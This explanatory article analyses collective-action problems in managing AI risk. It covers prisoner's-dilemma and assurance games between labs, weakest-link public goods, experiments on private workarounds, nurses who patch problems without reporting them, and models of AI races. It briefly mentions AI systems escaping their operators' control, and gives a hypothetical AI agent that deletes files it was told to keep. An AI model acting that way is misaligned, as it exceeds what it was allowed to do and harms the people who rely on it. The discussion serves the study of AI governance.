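# Collective-action problems in managing AI risk

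## What is a collective-action problem, and what is a local fix?

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain overgrazed pastures, polluted rivers and trade unions that struggle to sign up the workers they serve. AI researchers have since adopted it because many of the dangers that worry them would spread beyond the company or country where they began. For example, a model could help someone build a pathogen, or an AI system could escape its operators' control. The actors here are the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), the governments that regulate them, and the public. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum, Robert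 de Neufville (2021) distinguishes cases where private and collective interests mostly align, such as building common AI platforms, from AI races, where those interests diverge.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups of people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, though most social scientists of his day assumed they would. Firms in a competitive industry, for example, would all like a higher price, which they can get only by producing less. But a firm that cuts its output alone has less to sell and gets the same falling price as everyone else, so each firm leaves the cutting to the others. Olson found the same logic in lobbies, unions and states. He observed that no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism, so states tax. He thought small groups were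 more complicated, which matters for AI because there are few frontier labs.

Such groups fail to supply a public good, which is something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and that one person's use does not diminish. Olson's definition requires only the first condition, that nobody can feasibly withhold the good from anyone in the group. His examples are police protection and national defence. People who enjoy the good without contributing are free riding. Olson added that a public good is always public for a particular group. A tariff is a public good for the industry that lobbied for it but a burden on that industry's customers, so a group that solves its collective-action problem does not necessarily benefit everyone else.

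*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that much of AI safety is a public good, because a lab pays the full cost of its precautions but captures only part of the benefit. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the argument to training data that makes models safer. Once such data is public, every developer can use it, so each has a reason to let a competitor collect it. The same paper concedes that how much such work hurts a developer's competitive position depends on how customers respond to safety. This limits the argument considerably, because customers will pay for a chatbot that does not leak their files, and the market can supply that kind of safety reasonably well. Free riding is a problem mainly for safety measures that protect people who never bought the product.

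*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), describes how people acting in their own interest can ruin a shared resource. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin scores at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing because the other herdsmen bear the rest. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. This ends in ruin only if an extra animal does more total damage than it is worth, a condition Hardin left implicit. For example, if ten herdsmen share the pasture and each extra animal does 2 units of damage, spread equally among them, its owner gains 1 and loses 0.2. When all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2.

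The 1.8 units that the owner does not bear are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who acts. Hardin then discussed pollution, where a factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. AI risk looks more like the factory than the pasture. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that developers are likely to take much less care than they should, because one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry and most of the loss would fall on its competitors.

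Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", of which taxes and parking fines are everyday examples. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he later narrowed his diagnosis to an "unmanaged commons". That was fair, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had documented villages that managed their commons well.

### Two games between two labs

Two labs, A and B, each have a new model. Each lab can test its model thoroughly before release (careful) or ship it early (careless). Higher scores are better.

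| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A careless | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If A expects B to test, A gets 4 points by shipping early and 3 by testing. If A expects B to ship early, A gets 1 point by shipping early and 0 by testing. Shipping early is one point better either way. B has the same payoffs, so both ship early and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by testing.

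A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) uses these two conditions, taken from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, as the standard definition of a social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats collective action in general as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

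Trust does not help these labs, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still earn more by shipping early. A penalty of more than 1 point for carelessness would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. But someone must be able to collect that penalty from both labs, and neither lab can do this itself. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote of the international version that when the game is played only once, decentralised choice is "fatal to the collective good".

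Now change one number. Suppose a disaster that one careless lab sets off would hit that lab as well, and eat much of what it won by shipping early. The 4 becomes 2. (A fuller model would lower other scores too; changing one at a time makes the effect easier to see.)

| Assurance game | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A careless | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

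Against a careful rival, A now earns 3 by testing and 2 by shipping early, so it tests. Against a careless rival, A still ships early, because that earns 1 and testing earns 0. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and defects only when it doubts the other will cooperate. The labs can end up both testing, for 3 each, or both shipping early, for 1 each. In either case, neither lab can do better by changing its choice alone.

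A's best choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Testing gives A an average score of 3*p*, while shipping early gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*, so testing is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Anything that raises each lab's confidence in the other above that level, such as inspections, published test results or a good record, therefore solves the problem without penalties. A penalty would still be a useful supplement, since taking half a point off the careless scores lowers the required confidence from one half to one quarter.

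Which game the labs are in depends on how much of the disaster's harm a lone careless lab expects to suffer. If that expected loss is *d*, the lab's payoff is 4 − *d*. If *d* is below 1, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma and need enforcement. If it is above 1, they face an assurance game and need trust. The remedy therefore depends as much on the labs' beliefs about the danger as on the danger itself.

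People may also be more willing to cooperate than one would expect from the scores alone. Jagers and colleagues report ample evidence that the vast majority are conditional cooperators, who will do their part if others do theirs. But most of that evidence comes from small groups, and they warn that large problems involve representatives who act on behalf of others. For example, a chief executive who is willing to hold back still has to answer to shareholders.

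### Shared faults and local fixes

A shared fault is a source of risk to many actors that none of them can remove alone. The reward for shipping early in the prisoner's dilemma is one example, because A's good conduct does not reduce what B can gain. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics, describes a more tangible one. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) may have common weaknesses because they run on common components. A bank that tests its own agent carefully can still be in trouble if every agent it deals with fails at the same time. The comparison found only six papers across the two fields that addressed such collective failures, the fewest for any theme it tracked.

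A local fix is a measure that reduces one actor's own exposure or meets its own obligations while leaving the shared problem in place. For example, a lab might train its chatbot to refuse questions about making pathogens. This makes its own product safer, but a person who wants the answer can try a competitor's chatbot. A state might require safety tests for every model on sale within its borders, yet someone abroad can still use an untested model to attack that state's hospitals over the internet. A citizen might agree on a password with her elderly parents so that a fraudster with a clone of her voice cannot talk them out of their savings, but the fraudster can then call someone else.

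All three measures are sensible, and the people who take them would be unwise to stop. The mistake is to count them as though they had removed the fault. (Whether private protection also draws effort away from a common repair is a further question, on which there are experiments.)

### How separate efforts combine

But local fixes sometimes do add up to a solution. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that how much of a public good everyone gets may depend on the smallest contribution or the largest, rather than on the sum, as economists had long assumed. Barrett's *Why Cooperate* (2007) sorted global public goods along the same lines, into those that depend on aggregate effort, the weakest link or a single best effort. Anomaly's review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate* (2009), gives the standard examples: slowing climate change depends on aggregate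 effort, eradicating polio on the weakest link, and deflecting an asteroid on a single best effort.

Suppose three labs put 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety. The table shows how much protection everyone gets under each rule, and how much they get if either the lab doing the most or the lab doing the least adds 2 units.

| Rule | Efforts of 5, 3, 1 | Best lab goes from 5 to 7 | Worst lab goes from 1 to 3 |
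|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakest decides | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best suffices | 5 | 7 | 5 |

**In some problems, efforts add up.** Collecting safety data and finding flaws in software that everyone uses are examples. Every local effort helps, but the total is too small. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models actors who each choose how much effort to spend on a system they all depend on. Each actor stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than the benefit it would receive, ignoring the benefit to the others.

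Suppose a total effort of *X* leaves a probability of failure of e^(−*X*), each unit of effort costs 1, and each of ten labs values success at 10. A lab acting for itself stops adding effort once its marginal benefit, 10 × e^(−*X*), falls to the cost of 1, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure. If the labs acted for all ten, they would continue until 100 × e^(−*X*) fell to 1, which would leave a 1 per cent chance. Varian shows that adding more such actors leaves total effort unchanged when each acts for itself, while the total that would be best for the group keeps rising. If the actors differ, the one with the most to gain per unit of cost makes all the effort and the rest free ride.

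**The weakest effort decides everyone's protection.** Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation is close to this case. If five labs guard a model that can design pathogens and a sixth publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download, the first five have prevented little. But a lab gains nothing by free riding if its own laxity reduces the protection it gets, and Hirshleifer found the shortfall in protection considerably milder than when efforts add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments and strongly confirmed it.

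The weakest-link case is less comforting than it sounds, because it has the structure of the assurance game, so it is also stable for everyone to match everyone else's *low* effort. It also works best when actors are similar, and those in the AI industry are not. In Varian's model, the actor with the highest cost of effort sets the level for all, so each new entrant could lower that level further. Local fixes do little for this kind of problem until every actor has made one, at which point they solve it completely.

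A weakest-link system needs a different remedy. If careless labs had to compensate everyone else for a failure, a lab sure of full compensation would have no reason to take care itself, and one careless lab is enough to make the whole system fail. Varian instead recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. The standard also gives everyone the same level of care to aim for, out of the many they might settle on.

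Few real cases fit a pure type. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions affect the outcome more than high ones but don't fully determine it. Guarding dangerous models against theft is probably a weaker-link good, because having one poorly defended target is better than having six, and delaying a capability's spread by a year is useful.

**Sometimes the best single effort is enough.** A reliable method for finding hidden flaws in a model would have to be invented only once. If some lab can and will invent it alone, the lack of a method isn't a collective-action problem in the strict sense, and that lab's local fix works for everyone. However, Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in effort is worst in this class, because each capable actor would rather wait for another to do the work.

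Blomquist and colleagues are hopeful that findings will spread, since AI researchers tend to publish early and share code. But they recognize that some safety tools also improve a model's capabilities, and a state that wants to stay ahead may keep those tools to itself. A second obstacle deserves more weight than they give it. A published method protects nobody until labs use it, which takes time and money. Even if inventing a method requires only the best effort, safety can still depend on the weakest link when labs have to adopt it.

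Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that national rules can serve as building blocks for international ones, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food. A country that makes its airliners safer protects its own passengers immediately, whatever its neighbours do. National AI rules should build up in the same way where the harm is mostly domestic, as with an unreliable system in a hospital. But when a danger crosses borders at once, the countries that act first benefit much less from their own rules.

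### When the trouble is disagreement

Olson argued that collective action can fail even when everyone in the group agrees about the common good and how to achieve it. People can also fail to act together because they don't agree that there is a problem. The two failures look the same from outside because in both cases nobody takes precautions.

A lab that thinks the danger is imaginary would see testing as a cost with no benefit, so it might score mutual carelessness at 4 and mutual care at 3. Dawes's second condition then fails, and the lab would not think it faced a collective-action problem. It would turn down an agreement even if every rival were certain to keep it, though evidence about the risk might change its mind. A government could still impose a rule, but that would coerce the lab without the mutual agreement Hardin describes.

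Milder disagreement is harmful too. Suppose A expects to suffer from a disaster it caused (*d* = 2), while B expects to escape (*d* = 0). A is playing the assurance game and would test if B did. B is playing the prisoner's dilemma and will ship early regardless. A foresees this and ships early too, so each gets a payoff of 1. Confidence-building would not help, because A is right to distrust B. A penalty on B alone would be enough, because A would then test voluntarily.

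*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* finds that papers on race incentives largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and mainly dispute whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Those papers come from people who chose to write about the subject, and executives and ministers may see it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) maintains that safety measures go untaken even when all stakeholders favour them, but one of its examples undercuts the claim. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 order, which had required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. That looks more like a new administration pursuing a different aim than a group failing to act on a shared one.

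Jagers and colleagues note that disputed evidence is typical of large problems. Fishermen can see that an inshore fishery is in decline, but detecting the build-up of gases in the atmosphere takes a good deal of science. Anomaly argues that the term "public good" suits only outcomes that everyone recognises as good whatever their moral views, and he criticises Barrett for applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning. Avoiding an AI catastrophe easily meets that standard, but a general slowdown of AI development does not, because some people would lose by it and others doubt the danger that would justify it.

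Disagreement can also cause harm when nobody is selfish. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* cites the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone takes a harmful step by mistake rises with the number of well-meaning actors deciding separately on imperfect knowledge. If each of five labs has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With ten labs it is 65 per cent. A fine would do little to deter a lab that sincerely believes its release is harmless. The lab would do better to ask the other labs, before the release, why they had held back.

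## Why do private workarounds weaken a shared repair?

Four households share a well whose water has gone bad. Repairing the well costs 8 in total. A household can instead fit a filter to its own tap for 3, which cleans that household's water completely but does nothing for the neighbours. The filter is a workaround, a local fix that lets someone carry on as though the shared fault were gone.

Suppose one household buys a filter. It then has no reason to pay for the repair or to press the neighbours to arrange one. It also no longer tastes the contamination, so it won't complain to whoever looks after the well if the water gets worse. The other three households have to split the whole bill.

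| Households sharing the repair | Cost to each of them | Total spending, with filters for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | no repair | 12 |

The repair costs each household less than a filter if three or four of them share it. With only two sharing, each would owe 4, which is more than the filter's price of 3. So once two households buy their own filters, the other two do as well. The four filters cost 12 in total, compared with 8 for the repair, and the well is still bad.

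If a household leaves the shared repair to buy its own filter, it spends 3 when it could have spent 2, provided its neighbours would have paid their shares. But it may still leave if it doubts that they will pay. Suppose the repair needs a payment of 2 from each of four households, each must pay before it knows what the others will do, and nobody gets a refund if the money falls short. A household that pays in and sees the repair fail has lost 2 and still needs a filter, so it spends 5 in total. Paying in is the better choice only if the chance that all three neighbours pay is above two-thirds. If the neighbours decide independently, the household has to be more than 87 per cent sure that each one will pay. A guaranteed refund would solve this problem, because the household would then pay 2 if the repair went ahead and 3 if it did not, which is never worse than buying the filter at once.

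Buying a filter is not free riding, because the household takes nothing from its neighbours, but the repair loses its money all the same.

If filters cost less than 2 each, four of them would be cheaper than the repair, and the households should buy them instead. If they cost between 4 and 8, two households would still rather repair the well than buy filters, so the repair would fail only if three households dropped out.

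### Experiments on self-reliance

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave a very similar choice to 160 people at Leiden University, in groups of four. Each person received 10 points a round for 10 rounds and could put them into a group pool, put them into a private pool or keep them. If the group pool reached 160 points by the end, everyone in the group kept their remaining points. If it didn't, only people whose private pool had reached its own target kept theirs, and the rest lost everything.

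An equal share of the group target was 40 points. The private target ranged from 80 points, twice an equal share, down to 40. When the private target was 80 points, 80 per cent of participants solved the problem together. When it was 40, 99 per cent solved it alone, which is unsurprising because sharing saved no points.

On average, groups turned to the joint solution only when acting alone cost more than 1.7 times an equal share. The filter in the example costs 1.5 times an equal share, so on this evidence the four households would probably buy filters. Waste was worst at intermediate prices, where some members paid into the group pool while others protected themselves.

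The data give little support for the idea that selfishness led people to go their own way. People who had given less than their share when private protection was expensive were no more likely than generous contributors to switch to it when it became cheap. A separate test of how much participants would sacrifice for a stranger weakly predicted what they gave to the group pool (a correlation of 0.17) but not what they put into their private pools. Gross and De Dreu caution that their design cannot separate a preference for independence from a fear that others would let the group down, because the private solution was safe and the joint one was risky.

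In another version of the experiment, participants could punish one another. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. Groups solved the problem jointly more often, but free riding did not fall. The most generous contributors mainly punished the people who were protecting themselves. Those people punished them back, and the groups ended up poorer overall. Penalties between peers may therefore do less good when some of them think it is legitimate to protect themselves instead.

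Everyone in that study had the same means. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) also tested groups with unequal means in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*. They put 200 people into 50 groups of four and set the cost of the joint solution at 180 points, or 45 each. In half the groups, every member had 90 points a round. In the others, two members had 120 and two had 60. The private solution cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points, or was unavailable.

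When no private solution was available, 78 per cent of groups solved the problem, and unequal groups did about as well as equal ones. Joint solutions became rarer as the private solution got cheaper. At a price of 45 points, none of the equal groups reached a joint solution, and 93 per cent of their members protected themselves instead. At the same price, 26 per cent of the unequal groups still reached a joint solution, but only 55 per cent of all members of unequal groups protected themselves.

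The collapse of cooperation did little harm in the equal groups, because private protection at 45 points cost no more than sharing. The harm was in the unequal groups. The two poorer members had 120 points between them, so they could not raise 180 without help, and they could not afford private protection at 65 or 75 points. The richer members could, and often contributed nothing. The poorer members put more of their points into the joint pool than anyone else and ran the highest risk of losing everything. The gap in earnings widened as private protection got cheaper.

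When the poorer members gave less, the richer ones tended to withdraw their support and protect themselves. When only the richer members could afford the private solution, the poorer ones responded by giving more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer members used the private solution partly to coerce the poorer ones.

Participants in the study also voted on whether to hand the decision to an outsider. In the unequal groups, 51 per cent of the poorer members and 37 per cent of the richer voted to do so. The 61 people who played the outsiders favoured joint solutions and would have narrowed the gap in earnings considerably. The richer members, who had a private way out, were therefore less keen on an authority that would have made them share, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to create such an authority to keep private workarounds from weakening a shared repair.

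The groups in these experiments were small and played for modest sums, about €11.60 a person in the 2020 study. Private protection worked perfectly, and the fault was obvious to everyone, so the experiments show how workarounds take money away from a repair but cannot show how they hide the need for one.

### Patching without reporting

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. A few were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicine. Most were what they called problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, broken or late.

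Tucker and Edmondson distinguish two ways nurses respond to a problem. In first-order problem solving, the nurse gets hold of whatever is missing and carries on. In second-order problem solving, she also acts on the cause, for example by telling the department responsible. Even though they counted any action that drew attention to the problem as second-order, only 7 per cent of responses qualified.

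One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and the people who stocked the linen never found out that they had sent her unit too little. By contrast, a nurse on a cancer ward received a child from intensive care on a specialised bed that should have stayed behind. She returned the bed and also rang the manager of the intensive care unit, which nurses rarely did, to explain what had happened so that it would not happen again.

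The nurses were diligent and cared about their patients. The researchers had mostly picked hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, and nine out of ten nurses they followed for a whole shift stayed on unpaid, by 45 minutes on average, to finish caring for their patients. Nurses spent 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have removed, which left even less time to trace the causes. They also felt good about solving problems alone, and 70 per cent of those interviewed thought their manager expected it of them. "There's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures," Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002).

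A manager who hears no complaints therefore cannot conclude that all is well. Tucker and Edmondson argue that a hospital needs the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then makes a fuss about it. They found that managers were more likely to hear about problems when physically present on the unit. They recommend protecting people who speak up and following through on what they report. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes but stopped because nobody listened.

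The study's observations show that a fault can trouble competent people every day without coming to the attention of those who could remove it. They do not prove that patching caused the nurses' silence. The study includes a diagram of how patching might contribute to silence, but it had no comparison group of nurses who were unable to patch. Busy people who expect to be ignored might say little in any case.

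### When the best complainers leave

The economist Albert Hirschman described a related loss in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. His best-known example is a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality notice the decline first and would fight hardest against it. If there is a private school nearby, they are also the first to leave, and the public school loses the people most likely to have made it improve.

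Exit would matter less if it sent a clear signal of its own. When customers leave a shop, it loses money and has to find out why they left. Labaree (2021) argues in *No Exit* that public schools do not respond to departures in this way and change only when dissatisfied people stay and fight. The families who leave also do not escape completely. The blog post *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* points out that they still live in a community that the public school shapes.

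Hirschman's mechanism weakens a shared repair only if the people who leave would have pressed for it. In *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Magness asks what would happen if vouchers, which let parents spend public money at private schools, drew away the most racist parents. His example is the American South of the late 1950s and early 1960s, where some white parents saw vouchers as a way to keep their children in segregated schools. A school could well be better off without those parents' influence.

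Drinking water provides some evidence from outside the classroom. *When Trust Pays* (2022), a chapter in the book *The Profits of Distrust*, found that Americans who drink tap water are more likely than those who drink bottled water to support paying higher rates to improve the pipes. It also found that places with higher electoral turnout have fewer violations of water-quality standards. Both findings fit Hirschman's argument, but they are correlations. Distrust of government may lead people both to buy bottled water and to oppose higher rates, in which case taking away the bottled water would not change their minds about the rates.

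The same book complicates his picture of who complains. In *Speaking Up or Opting Out*, Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer (2022) found that members of ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to complain to the utility when their tap water fails, and attribute this to a history of marginalisation. Some people who keep quiet have noticed the fault but don't expect a complaint to help.

In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz described Americans who buy bottled water, organic food and other products to keep pollution out of their bodies. He called this an inverted quarantine because the buyers try to isolate themselves from a danger that is everywhere, whereas an ordinary quarantine isolates the danger. In his account, people who switch to bottled water stop worrying about tap water, so support for spending on the pipes weakens and the pipes get worse.

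So far this is Hirschman's argument applied to shopping, but Szasz adds that the protection is largely an illusion. Bottled water is not reliably purer, and nobody can buy their own air. He told UC Santa Cruz (2007) that the false belief in being protected produces "political anesthesia", meaning that people lose the urge to act together. In a later interview with UC Santa Cruz (2008), he said these shoppers had recognised the problem but given up hope of a collective solution. That leaves the direction of cause uncertain. If people give up hope first and shop afterwards, the shopping is more a symptom than a cause. Buying organic food might even get some people interested in farming policy.

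### What workarounds are good for

It is still reasonable to use a private workaround while waiting for a shared repair, because a repair can take years and a household with a baby needs clean water tonight. Tucker and Edmondson's second-order problem solving includes the workaround, since a nurse who reported the missing linen but left her patients in dirty beds would have done her job badly.

Workarounds also protect people when the repair never comes. The 2020 experiment supports this, although its title suggests otherwise. When groups had no private solution, about a fifth of them failed, and their members lost everything they had kept. When private protection was cheap, nearly everyone in the equal groups was safe. If the aim was to keep people safe at a reasonable cost, the cheap workaround did better than cooperation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that self-reliance avoids the free-rider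 problem and may protect people from coercion by their group.

A workaround can also serve as a trial for the other households, but only if the first household tells them what it found. If its filter fails within a month, the other three learn something about the contamination without buying a filter themselves. If it works, a larger version might be the cheapest way to treat the whole well.

One way to keep the benefits of private workarounds and limit the damage is to make everyone pay for the shared repair, including those who leave. If each of the four households owes 2 for the well whether or not it buys a filter, buying one raises its bill from 2 to 5, and the repair is still funded. Similarly, parents who choose private schools generally still pay for public ones through their taxes. But a tax cannot make those parents attend school meetings, so the public schools still lose the information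 and pressure they would have provided. A duty to report faults would recover some of the information, though probably little of the pressure.

### Workarounds against AI risk

The filter in the example works perfectly, but no private measure gives complete protection against a global disaster. A partial workaround need not undermine the shared repair. Suppose bad water would cost each household 10, and a filter prevents only half of that. A household with a filter would still lose 5, so it should be willing to pay its 2 towards the well. It has no reason to pay only if the filter prevents more than 80 per cent of the harm. By this reasoning, a lab or a government that has protected itself against a small part of the danger from AI should be nearly as willing as before to pay for common measures.

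A household acts on what it *believes* the filter does, so a filter that stops half the harm but is advertised as stopping nine-tenths will draw people away from the shared repair just as well as one that works. Szasz's history of the fallout-shelter panic of 1961 is somewhat reassuring here. Americans received plenty of advice about surviving a nuclear war at home, but most of them came to see that a basement bunker would not save them, and only a few hundred thousand ever built one. People are probably harder to mislead about surviving nuclear war than about bottled water. Buying a filter also leaves less money for the well. A household with only 4 to spend has 1 left after buying its filter, however much it wants to repair the well. Safety researchers' time is limited in the same way.

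The 78 per cent of groups that cooperated when they had no private workaround offer little reassurance about AI. Those groups had four members, who knew exactly what the solution cost and saw after every round what each of them had paid. Nobody knows what it would take to make advanced AI safe, and some of those who would have to contribute doubt that anything needs fixing.

The nurses are a closer parallel, because a workaround can hide a fault without being perfect. Suppose a company finds that its AI agent deletes files it was told to keep, and the cause is a component that many other companies use. The company adds a filter that blocks the deletions. Its customers are fine, but neither the supplier nor the other companies learn about the fault. A company with competitors also has a reason to stay silent that the nurses did not have, because it could lose business by admitting the fault.

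Hirschman's argument applies mainly to smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud and attacks on software, where money buys decent protection. A large bank can hire security staff that a small charity can't afford, and it also has more influence over legislation. If the most influential institutions can pay to protect themselves from everyday harms, there may be less pressure for common rules, including rules that would also have reduced the dangers money can't protect anyone from.

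## Why would a lab that fears disaster still race?

Anthropic and xAI are both racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Yet Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. No lab could escape a catastrophe that reached everyone, so one might expect a lab that takes the danger seriously to slow down.

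Economists and game theorists have built models in which every lab fears disaster, reasons correctly and races anyway. These models show that fear and racing are compatible. But they rest on assumptions rather than on records of what labs decided and why, so they can't rule out that these leaders exaggerate their fears.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking more care slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a team's precautions reduce the risk of disaster only if that team wins.

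A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up.

Suppose A has a capability of 0.9, B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A would like to be safer, but if it chose 0.7, its score (capability minus safety) would drop to 0.2. B could then win with a safety level just below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to B and losing only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so B would take the gamble. When A chooses 0.6, B would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to match A's score, and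 it gets 0.3 by losing anyway. A therefore can't raise its safety above 0.6 without giving B a reason to undercut it.

The table shows the average chance of disaster in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
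| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Having more teams also raises it, and the reason is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team's safety is then *μ* / (*en*) for *n* teams. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from the cut only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore has less reason to avoid cutting safety as the number of teams grows.

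Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling on safety, because it would seldom win otherwise. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has neither reason to cut safety. However, the rows with an enmity of 0.5 show that the risk is sometimes lower when all teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

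Another exception is that adding teams can lower the risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (say *μ* = 5, with an enmity of 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The finding about information is hard to reconcile with the assurance game, in which inspections and published test results help the labs to trust each other. An inspector could easily find out both how careful a lab is, which may reassure its rival, and how close it is, which may make the rival panic. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can also get in the way of building trust.

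### When would a safety rule help?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a government should step into such a race. In their model, labs compete in pairs over many rounds, and labs that do badly tend to copy those that do well. A lab that skips safety work saves money and moves *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed), but it has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. The first lab to finish takes the prize, and labs that finish together share it.

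In a short race, the final prize is far larger than anything the labs earn on the way. If both are careful, each gets half the prize. If both are careless, they get it *s* times sooner, which in the model multiplies the payoff per round by *s*, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. The labs are better off both being careful if (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, that is, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

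A single lab, however, compares its own prospects with and without care. Carelessness wins it the whole prize instead of half against a careful rival, and half instead of nothing against a careless one. If the lab is equally likely to meet either, carelessness triples its expected prize, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Once those are included, care is the better choice only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

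If careless labs are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, labs take care without a rule. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they face a collective-action problem, and a rule would help them. Below 33 per cent, they are careless and are better off that way, so Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule would do harm by delaying the benefits.

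That last conclusion ignores people outside the race, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racing labs' average payoff. A 30 per cent risk might be a good bet for a company that can lose only its own winnings, but it would be a terrible one for a city that shares the consequences and none of the profit. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the setback among the racing labs and found the same thresholds for short races, but this still leaves out everyone else.

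In a long race, the final prize is far off, so income from each round matters more and careful labs usually come to dominate. They can even be more careful than is good for them, in which case Han and colleagues recommend that the government encourage risk-taking. In both short and long races, more competitors widen the range of conditions in which private and collective interests conflict. In a short race, one careless lab in the group is enough to beat all the careful ones.

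### Racing at an expected loss

A lab may race even when it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had started. Suppose three labs are racing, the winner's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster would cost each lab 200 whether or not it took part. Winning is worth 100 if there is no disaster. A lab that stays in the race has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects to gain 0.7 × 100/3, or about 23, from the prize and to lose 0.3 × 200, or 60, from the disaster, a net loss of about 37. If it quits and the others carry on as before, it gives up its chance at the prize and still expects to lose 60, so it stays. It would quit only if its departure cut the risk of disaster by about 12 percentage points or more.

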